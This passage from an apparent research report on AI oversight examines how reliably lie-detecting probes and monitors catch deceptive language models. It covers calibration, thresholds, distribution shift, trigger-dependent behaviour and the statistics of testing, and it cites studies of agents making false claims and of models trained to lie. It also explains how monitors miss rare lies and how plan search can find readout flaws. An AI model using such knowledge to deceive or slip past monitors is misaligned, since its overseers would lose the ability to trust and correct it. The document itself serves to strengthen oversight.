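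GPT-4.1 mini itself scored 97.8%. Fine-tuning was by far the best method for the smaller model but only sixth of eight for the larger one, so a method's success on one model is a poor guide to how well it will work on another. Two of the methods that need no access to a model's internals also worked on much larger models. Truthful examples raised the share recovered from 26% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1, and the "Unbiased AI" transcript raised it from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B.

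These percentages only approximate the share of the models' own knowledge that each method recovered, because the list of facts came from GPT-4.1 mini and the Qwen models may never have learned some of them. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, since those answers showed that the models knew something about the subject. The results may therefore be too optimistic for facts that a model always lies about.

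Casademunt and colleagues had more success at detecting false answers. They asked each model to grade its own answers as if another model had written them. The larger Qwen model flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones, while the smaller flagged 96% and 29%. A linear probe flagged 86% of untruthful answers and 43% of truthful ones for the larger model, and 69% and 3% for the smaller. These figures would probably be worse over all answers, because the researchers left out those that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. A flag may be reason enough to delay a release, even though it does not show what the model is hiding.

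### When a readout should decline to answer

A readout that answers every question will sometimes guess. Under *selective prediction*, it answers only when its confidence is above a chosen level. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows the trade-off:

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 |
| 800 | 24 | 3% | 776 |
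| 500 | 5 | 1% | 495 |

The strictest setting cuts the wrong answers from 100 to 5, but the overseer then learns fewer than half of the facts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the overseer does about the 500 questions the readout leaves unanswered. Abstaining is fairly safe if those questions go to human experts or the decision waits. But if the overseer takes the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing is wrong, every abstention on a case that should raise an alarm becomes a miss. A selective readout's error rate is therefore of little use without knowing what share of questions it answers.

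Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built truth probes that can abstain and tested them on 16 open models. For each model, they trained one probe to detect true statements, another to detect false ones and a third to detect made-up statements about which the model could know nothing, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A formula turns the three scores into probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". The combined probe can therefore indicate that the model has no knowledge of a statement, which is different from abstaining when it cannot classify the statement.

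They also tested the probes on subjects other than the one used in training. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on cities averaged 0.63 on all statements and 0.82 on those where they did not abstain. For probes trained on medicines, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.88, and for those trained on word definitions, from 0.81 to 0.86.

*Conformal prediction* supplies the rule for abstaining. It uses calibration data, a set of labelled examples that played no part in training the probe. The method first computes how badly each possible label fits a new statement:

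misfit = (1 − (probability of this label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

If the probabilities are 0.7 for "true", 0.2 for "false" and 0.1 for "neither", the misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The method compares these with the misfits of the correct labels in the calibration data, and keeps a label only if more than about 10% of the calibration examples have a misfit at least as large. If 40% of them have a misfit of 0.25 or more, but only 6% have one of 0.75 or more, the method keeps only "true", and the probe gives that answer. If 15% had a misfit of 0.75 or more, the method would also keep "false", and the probe would abstain. The probe also abstains if the method keeps no label.

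If new statements come from the same source as the calibration data, the labels the probe keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. Statisticians also call this "coverage", but it is different from the share of questions that get a usable answer. A probe that always kept all three labels would meet the guarantee but give no usable answers.

The guarantee counts abstentions as successes, so the share of answers that are correct can be lower than 90%. Suppose that a probe abstains on 300 of 1,000 statements by keeping all three labels, then gives a single answer for each of the other 700 and gets 100 of those wrong. The labels it keeps include the correct one in 900 cases, which meets the guarantee, but only 600 of its 700 answers (86%) are correct.

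The average can also hide poor results on the questions that matter most. If a readout keeps the correct label for 94% of routine questions but only 14% of sensitive ones, and 5% of all questions are sensitive, the average is still 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of uneven results between groups, but gives procedures that guarantee a rate for a large group chosen in advance. An overseer could therefore calibrate a readout on sensitive questions alone, given enough of them with known answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers ways to measure how far a method falls short of such a guarantee.

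None of these guarantees apply when new cases differ from the calibration data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated a simpler probe only on true and false statements. On one Gemma 2 model, it labelled 98% of the statements about invented cities true or false instead of abstaining. Information that a model withholds may also be unlike anything in the calibration data, because an overseer can calibrate only on questions whose answers are known.

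## Why does high average accuracy not rule out rare, serious failures?

A readout can answer 99.5% of test questions correctly and still be wrong about every case that could cause a disaster. The dangerous cases may be too few to affect the average much, or the reported score may be a poor guide to accuracy at the threshold an overseer will use. Dangerous cases may also become more common once the model is in use, and a system that searches for plans that look good may select the ones the readout gets wrong. These problems are separate, so ruling out one does not rule out the others.

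### Small classes disappear into the average

Suppose an overseer tests a readout on 100,000 questions, 100 of which involve tampering with a sensor. The readout gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. Those 500 could include all 100 tampering questions.

In general, if the overall error rate is ε (epsilon) and a class of cases makes up a share π (pi) of the test set, the errors within the class cannot outnumber the errors in the whole test. So:

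error rate within the class ≤ ε / π

In the example, the limit is 0.5% / 0.1%, or 500%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on tampering, the readout could make only ten mistakes in the entire test. Adding more questions about tampering is usually easier. If they made up 20% of the test, an overall error rate of 0.5% would limit the error rate on tampering to 2.5%.

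Mistakes often cluster in this way because they share a cause. For example, a reporter that simulates human judgment makes all its errors on plans that fool people.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) therefore reports a classifier's accuracy on its worst group as well as its average, but this requires someone to define the groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) instead estimates performance on the worst subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the data, such as 20%. A good result at 20% gives little assurance about much smaller groups. If the readout is wrong on 0.5% of the worst fifth, those errors make up 0.1% of all cases, which could include every tampering question in the example.

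### Ranking scores hide the tail

The AUROC has a similar weakness, because it averages over all pairs of a lie and an honest answer. Suppose 990 of 1,000 lies score above every honest answer and the other 10 score below every honest answer. The readout ranks 99% of the pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.99. But to catch even one of those 10 lies, the overseer would have to set the threshold so low that every honest answer also raised an alarm.

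The AUROC is also 0.99 if 1% of honest answers score above every lie and the rest score below every lie. An overseer who can tolerate false alarms on at most 0.5% of honest answers must then set the threshold above every lie, so the readout catches none of them.

Real monitors can come close to this. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for instance with a notice from a supposed authority. Another model compared what the agents told the user with a log of what they had done. The researchers then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations to detect false claims. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, but the share it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

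| False-alarm rate per turn | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

Runs in the study averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm would be higher than the rates in the first column.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how quickly false alarms add up over repeated attempts. If an agent attempts a harmless task ten times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An overseer who will accept false alarms on only 5% of tasks therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one who will accept them on 5% of attempts.

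Gao tested monitors on predicting whether an agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. At a threshold fixed in advance for false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and so treats the evidence as insufficient. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. A monitor with an AUROC above 0.9 can therefore be useful or useless, and an overseer can tell which only by counting its misses at the threshold they intend to use.

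### Cases that are rare in the test but common in use

Even with the right threshold, the error rate measured in a test is misleading if the mix of cases later changes. Suppose that 1% of test conversations are long sessions with an AI agent, and that the readout is wrong in half of these and right in all other conversations, for an overall error rate of 0.5%. If customers then use the model mostly as an agent, and long sessions rise to 40% of conversations, the error rate rises to 20%.

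The general rule is:

error rate in use ≤ W × ε

Here W is the largest factor by which any kind of case becomes more common. Each kind adds its share of cases times its error rate to the overall error rate, so no kind's contribution can grow by more than a factor of W. In the example, W is 40, and the overall error rate reaches the limit of 40 × 0.5%, or 20%.

An overseer who knows how the mix will change can correct for it by multiplying each test error by the factor for its kind. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that these estimates become very uncertain when some kinds are scarce in the test. If a test of 10,000 questions includes ten of a kind that will become 100 times as common, one extra mistake among those ten raises the estimated error rate by a percentage point. If a kind does not appear in the test at all, W is infinite, and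 the overseer cannot estimate the error rate in use from the test results without a further assumption, such as that the new cases resemble the old ones.

The mix of cases can change between testing and use for innocent reasons. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. The mix can also change because a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

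Srivastava proves a limit on what anyone can learn from a model's outputs. Two models might behave identically except when a certain trigger appears, at which point one is safe and the other always causes harm. If the trigger appears in one test case in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the two models will look the same. If the trigger appears in half of all real use, any estimate of the harm rate based on those tests will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

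The same reasoning applies to testing a readout that errs only when the trigger appears. Srivastava also shows that an evaluator who can probe a model's internals and has samples from real use can estimate the risk. However, the evaluator has to correct for the probe's errors, which requires already knowing how accurate the probe is on those samples.

### A search can find the exceptions

In the examples so far, the dangerous cases turn up by chance. A planning algorithm can make them far more likely, even if nobody designed it to deceive. Suppose the SmartVault's AI chooses among 1,000 plans, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of both fooling the readout and looking better than every honest plan. The chance that at least one does so is:

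1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%

With 1,000 plans, there is then a 63% chance that the AI carries out one that fools the readout, even though each plan has only a 0.1% chance of doing so. The figure is 9.5% with 100 plans and above 99.9% with 10,000. To keep it to 1% with 1,000 plans, the chance for each plan would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

The plans may not be independent. If all 1,000 were small variations on one idea, they might all fool the readout or none might, and the risk would stay close to 0.1%. But a planner that keeps refining the plans that score well could find a flaw in the readout much faster than random sampling would.

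*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies the same kind of formula to ordinary use, because developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million real queries. In ordinary use, that would mean about one bad answer in a million, but when an AI is choosing among plans, the bad plan is the one it carries out.

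Choosing among many candidates also makes a readout's average accuracy less relevant. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers and submit the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grows, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, so accuracy at lower scores stops mattering. Other ways of choosing can also miss correct answers. Llama 3 8B eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems in one mathematics set, but its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time.

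If the system instead accepts the first answer that passes a check, the result depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the check passes every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when human experts re-marked mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check, wrong answers were more common among those that had passed only after many failed attempts. An overseer should likewise be more suspicious of a plan if the readout rejected hundreds of others before passing it.

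Training a model against a learned score is another form of selection, and it also changes the mix of cases. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a model's answers move steadily away from the ones its scoring model learned from, which makes the scores less reliable. Repeatedly retraining the scoring model, with more weight on old examples that resemble the new answers, improved results on summarisation and chat. But this method reuses old examples, so it cannot help with kinds of answers missing from them.

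### Two perfect probes that disagree

A small experiment shows how a probe can pass every available test and then fail badly. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had language models play a game. The system prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1, such as the setting of an access flag. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

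| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects the secret value, and trains it only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In these conversations, the secret value is always the same as the answer the game calls for. A researcher who wanted to detect the called-for answer instead would label each conversation the same way, and logistic regression would produce the same probe. The labels cannot show which of the two the probe detects, however many ally conversations there are. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

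The ambiguity matters when a rival asks, because the secret value and the called-for answer are then opposites. The probe will rank rival conversations correctly if it follows the secret value, and in reverse if it follows the called-for answer. On these conversations, its AUROCs for the secret value and the called-for answer must add up to 1, since swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrect one.

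Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 differently worded instructions to lie to rivals and collected 1,000 conversations under each. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally conversations under a reference wording and kept it fixed for the other 14 wordings. Jayabahu also trained a new probe for each of those 14, again using only ally conversations. Under a wording that required the model to apply the rule to every rival without exception, both the fixed probe and the new one classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same set of rival conversations, however, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the new one had an AUROC of 0.080.

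A score of 0.080 is much worse than guessing. Given one rival conversation where the secret value was 1 and another where it was 0, the new probe ranked them in the wrong order 92% of the time. An overseer who could test only on ally conversations would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

Across the 14 wordings, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the new probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the fixed probe. But fixed probes are not always safer. In a harder version of the game, where the model had to work out the secret value by comparing two numbers, a probe from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000.

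The remedy is to train the probe on rival conversations too, labelled with the true value, so that the two explanations no longer fit equally well. Jayabahu tried this on a Gemma 2 model that had learned through rewards to always lie to rivals. Probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second group had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the difference. A more serious problem is that the remedy requires labelled examples of the model lying, which an overseer won't have if nobody has caught the model lying.

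Probes trained on ally conversations do not always fail on rival ones. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the secret value was, they still scored 0.815 and 0.969. In several of the models where the probes failed at the final layer, probes at earlier layers ranked rival conversations perfectly, much as probes at the middle layers did in the experiments with "Alice" and "Bob".

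The game is also very simple, since the model answers with a single character. Because the prompt states the secret value, even a successful probe may only be reading information copied from the prompt. No model lied reliably in the harder version. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often probes fail in practice, but the argument about identical labels applies whenever two explanations agree on every training example.

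### Would varied training data prevent these failures?

Some optimism is reasonable. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. Varied training data should also help, because a probe that relies on a quirk of one dataset will do badly on the others.

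Some experiments support this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements. A probe trained on a single unusual kind of lie scored only about 0.28 on ordinary statements, while one trained on all the kinds together did well on every dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In two simulated environments where agents carried out secret side tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and they improved with more training data.

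Their test on denials of a hidden goal is even better evidence. Nearly all of the training lies contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so a probe could succeed on them by detecting contradictions rather than tracking what the model believes. But detecting contradictions would not distinguish an honest denial from an identical false one. The probe's ranking of the two was near-perfect, which suggests that it had learned something closer to belief.

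More varied training data can clearly help a probe, but other results show that it does not do so reliably. Cooney and colleagues replaced one probe's training data with a more varied set and tested both versions on 31 models. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, and for one Qwen model it fell from 0.95 to 0.82. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108.

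Varied data cannot rule out rare, serious failures unless the truth is the only explanation that fits the labelled examples. In Jayabahu's game, adding conversations with allies in fifty languages would make the data more varied but just as ambiguous, while a few correctly labelled conversations with rivals would help. Overseers cannot collect such labels directly for questions that nobody can answer. They can plant secrets in models and train on those, but this helps only if real secrets look similar inside the network.

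The dangerous cases would also have to be close to the labelled ones in the space of activations. If an activation moves by a distance r, a linear probe's total, w·h + b, changes by at most r times the length of w. A case close enough to one the probe classifies confidently will therefore get the same classification. This bound does not help with cases further away, or show that the classification is correct. The probes that scored 0.080 and 0.986 were both linear, so their outputs varied smoothly, and an ally's message can differ from a rival's by a single word.

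For the risk to fall, the readout would have to improve faster than the search for plans expands. Suppose better training data cuts the chance that a given plan produces a false reading and looks best from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the planner considers 1,000 plans, the chance of carrying out such a plan falls from 63% to 9.5%. If it then considers 10,000 plans, the chance returns to 63%.

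## How much testing would show that a readout rarely fails?

In the release example, the developer could tolerate a miss rate of about 0.1%. To show by testing alone that a readout meets this target, the developer would have to test it on about 3,000 lies, and the readout would have to catch every one. Most practical complications raise this number.

### The rule of three

Suppose a readout has a miss rate of p, and an overseer tests it on n lies that are independent of one another. The chance that it catches them all is (1 − p)^n. If it does, the overseer can rule out any miss rate that would have made this result unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

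p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a readout has no misses in n independent cases, its miss rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a limit of 0.1%, the exact formula gives 2,995 cases. The tolerable miss rates in the earlier release table ranged from 9.7% down to 0.0087%, and showing that a readout meets them would take between 30 and about 34,000 cases.

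Only cases that should raise an alarm count towards n, because an honest answer contains no lie for the readout to miss. If 1% of a model's conversations contain a lie, the overseer has to check about 300,000 conversations to find 3,000 lies, and has to recognise them without the readout's help. Researchers can get lies faster from *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known hidden belief, goal or habit. Current tests are often far smaller. At its most sensitive setting, the AgentDecept probe caught all 37 runs with false claims, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.8%.

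The 95% confidence level means that a readout with a miss rate of 0.1% or more will pass the test at most 5% of the time. But a developer who independently tests 20 such readouts has up to a 64% chance that at least one passes. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a low miss rate if many other candidates failed first.

Requiring a perfect score is also hard on good readouts. One that misses 0.05% of lies, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching 3,000 in a row. An overseer can allow a few misses in exchange for a larger test:

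| Misses allowed | Lies needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% | Chance that a readout with a 0.05% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The overseer has to choose the row before testing, because anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### How often a bad readout would pass

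Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the calculation round. Kaur takes a model that gives harmful answers at a known rate and works out the chance that it gets through a safety test without giving any, which Kaur calls the *false-certification probability*. The figures apply equally to a readout if each test prompt is a lie and each harmful answer is a miss:

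| True failure rate | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. A readout that misses one lie in 1,000 would more often than not miss none in a test the size of AdvBench. Reducing the chance of wrongly certifying such a readout to below 1% would take more than 4,600 cases.

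Kaur still sees value in small tests. For a failure rate of 1%, 299 cases are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. A test too small to certify anything still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and Kaur urges developers to publish that bound instead of only reporting that they saw no failures. For example, no failures in 520 cases gives an upper bound of 0.57%.

An overseer also learns little from a clean result if a better readout would probably have produced the same one. Suppose the question is whether a readout's miss rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 cases without a miss, the odds that it is the higher rate are still 77% of their starting value. Cutting them to a tenth would take about 4,600 clean cases. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 would be enough. If they were 1 in 100,000 and half that, even 100,000 clean cases would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes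 that for failures this rare, overseers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests.

### Near-copies count for less

All these figures assume independent test cases, but researchers often produce cases by filling in templates or rewording a few originals. If a readout detects one lie about a forged invoice, it will probably detect the same lie with a different company name, so the second case adds little evidence.

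Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results from the same template are correlated, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical results. Suppose a test has 100 transcripts from each of 30 templates, 3,000 in all, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the transcripts are worth about 144 independent cases. If the test finds no misses, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2% on the miss rate, twenty times the target.

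Writing more transcripts from the same templates hardly helps, but adding templates does:

| Templates | Transcripts per template | Total transcripts | Effective number of cases (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 149 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,071 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Kaur warns that the effective number is only a rough guide and recommends modelling how failures vary between templates, though the result depends on the statistical model chosen. If the readout misses a fifth of the lies from about 9.5% of templates and none from the rest, its overall miss rate is 1.9%. A sample of 30 templates would then have a 5% chance of including none of the bad ones, which agrees with the 2% bound. Under the *beta-binomial* model that Kaur suggests, in which miss rates vary smoothly between templates, the bound for the same 3,000 transcripts is about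 0.7%. Both figures are well above 0.1%.

The overseer cannot tell from a test with no misses whether misses cluster, so they have to estimate ρ from other data, such as the misses at a stricter threshold, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. The 3,000 transcripts would then count as 30 cases, and the bound would be 9.5%.

Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The failure rate per prompt is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the rate that matters to users is the rate per response. Readers can't calculate that rate from the card, because it doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640 sampled.

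People who deliberately search for failures face a similar counting problem. If an expert tries a hundred ways to get a lie past a readout, and each attempt builds on the last, that counts as one trial, not a hundred. One such trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a single failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the search instead succeeded 85% of the time against an acceptable model, five failed searches would be weaker evidence than one failed search in the original example.

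To know how much evidence a search provides when it finds no flaws, the overseer needs a *positive control*, something with a known flaw that the searchers ought to find. For a readout, this could be a copy of the readout trained to ignore one kind of lie. Kaur found that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their searches find the flaws in them.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget in advance

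An overseer can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold. Gao starts with a limit on false alarms, such as 5% of harmless tasks, and a set of harmless tasks for calibration. If a task involves several readings, only the highest score counts, because one alarm is enough to interrupt the task. The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score among the calibration tasks, so a new task raises an alarm only if it scores higher.

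A threshold set at the highest calibration score is too low only if more than 5% of harmless tasks score above it. The chance that m independent calibration tasks all fall outside that top 5% is 0.95^m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. With 59 harmless tasks, the overseer can be 95% confident of staying within a 5% false-alarm budget. A 10% budget requires 29 tasks and a 1% budget requires 299. Having more tasks than the minimum lets the overseer choose a lower threshold, which catches more lies. For a 5% budget, the overseer can use the second-highest score as the threshold with 100 tasks, or the twelfth-highest with 372.

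None of this limits the miss rate. An overseer could calibrate for misses instead by setting the threshold at the lowest score among 2,995 known lies. But a single lie with an unusually low score might then make the threshold so low that most honest answers raise an alarm. The overseer therefore has to check the rates of misses and false alarms at the same threshold.

The guarantee covers only new tasks that are independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Gao's experiment with planted instructions shows how it can fail. Gao used 100 calibration tasks to set thresholds for a 10% budget, and the calculated upper bound on one probe's false-alarm rate was 8.9%. That probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new tasks (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with visible text did so on 20%. If the new tasks had come from the same distribution, the probe would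 have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms.

A monitor can also stay within its false-alarm budget on average but exceed it for some groups of users. With a 5% budget, one monitor that used only visible text raised false alarms on 2.7% of tasks overall, but on 14.3% of tasks set in the workplace chat app Slack.

In another experiment, Gao had only 23 calibration tasks, too few even for a 10% budget, so the rule allowed no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero, which would have looked like a success.

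### What engineers learned about testing

Engineers who certify aircraft software ran into these limits long ago, with much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

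Testing cannot show that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli considered such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing, which would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

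Some engineers hoped to do better by extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The trend implied that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and they see no way to rule that out except to run the program for a long time afterwards. A developer who retrains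 a readout after it misses a lie has the same problem, because the lies the old version caught are weaker evidence about the new version.

IEC 61508 is an international standard that covers safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but also notes that it is hard to show ultra-high reliability this way.

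The comparison with aircraft is partly encouraging for AI, because a miss rate of 0.1% is a modest target by aircraft standards and readouts are quick to test. Butler and Finelli, though generally pessimistic, found that testing to the one-in-a-billion standard would take only 16 days for a system that handles one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input. Release decisions are similarly infrequent, and a computer could score 3,000 saved transcripts in minutes. But overseers don't have thousands of independent examples of lies that they know are lies and that resemble the ones they fear.

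### What prior evidence can add

Besides testing a system, engineers look at how it works, how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining this evidence with tests lets engineers establish higher reliability than tests alone would, but not ultra-high reliability.

A sceptic's doubt about the prior evidence limits how much that evidence can add. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliners have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight and the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the certificate is wrong. The risk the passenger should assume falls as the aircraft flies without incident.

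A readout would follow the same pattern. Suppose an overseer has reasons to be 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.01%, but no idea how high it is otherwise. Before any tests, the chance of missing the next lie could be as high as 10%, since a readout with a miss rate above 0.01% might miss everything. After n test cases with no misses, the worst remaining possibility is a miss rate of about 1/n, which is low enough that the readout could have passed every test but still much higher than 0.01%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of missing the next lie is then at most about 0.01% + 0.04/n. About 45 such cases would bring this below 0.1%. An overseer who began with only 50% confidence would need about 300.

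These numbers are far smaller than 3,000, partly because they limit the miss rate averaged over the overseer's beliefs and do not rule out a bad miss rate with 95% confidence. The average is the right quantity for a single release decision. But the smaller numbers depend entirely on the initial 90% confidence, which is hard to justify when even the *Telling FIBS* probe had 6% misses.

Strigini also recommends *backup claims*, which are weaker claims that would probably hold even if the main one were false. If the overseer could be sure that the readout misses at most 5% of lies even if the main claim is false, the initial limit would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. The backup claim stops helping once the tests have made miss rates above 5% implausible.

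### Estimating events too rare to sample

Several recent methods estimate the probability of rare language model outputs from far fewer samples than the rule of three would suggest, sometimes without observing the output in question.

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which also published the SmartVault report, introduced the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed three very small models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens that are the top choice for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never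 have produced the token.

One family of methods, *importance sampling*, makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 tries, and a researcher changes the sampling so that it happens once in ten. In 500 tries it will happen about 50 times. If each occurrence was 1,000 times as likely under the new sampling as under the old, each counts as a thousandth of an event, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Wu and Hilton did this by choosing inputs that pushed the model towards the token.

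The other family, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding any input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton's main version takes activations from ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 activations yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the token. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still be dependent.

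Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever nobody can find an input that triggers the event. That could easily happen with a model that misbehaves only in response to a cue its overseers cannot guess.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same small models and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method searches among activations in stages. If one in ten of the activations that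 reach each stage gets past it, nine stages are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

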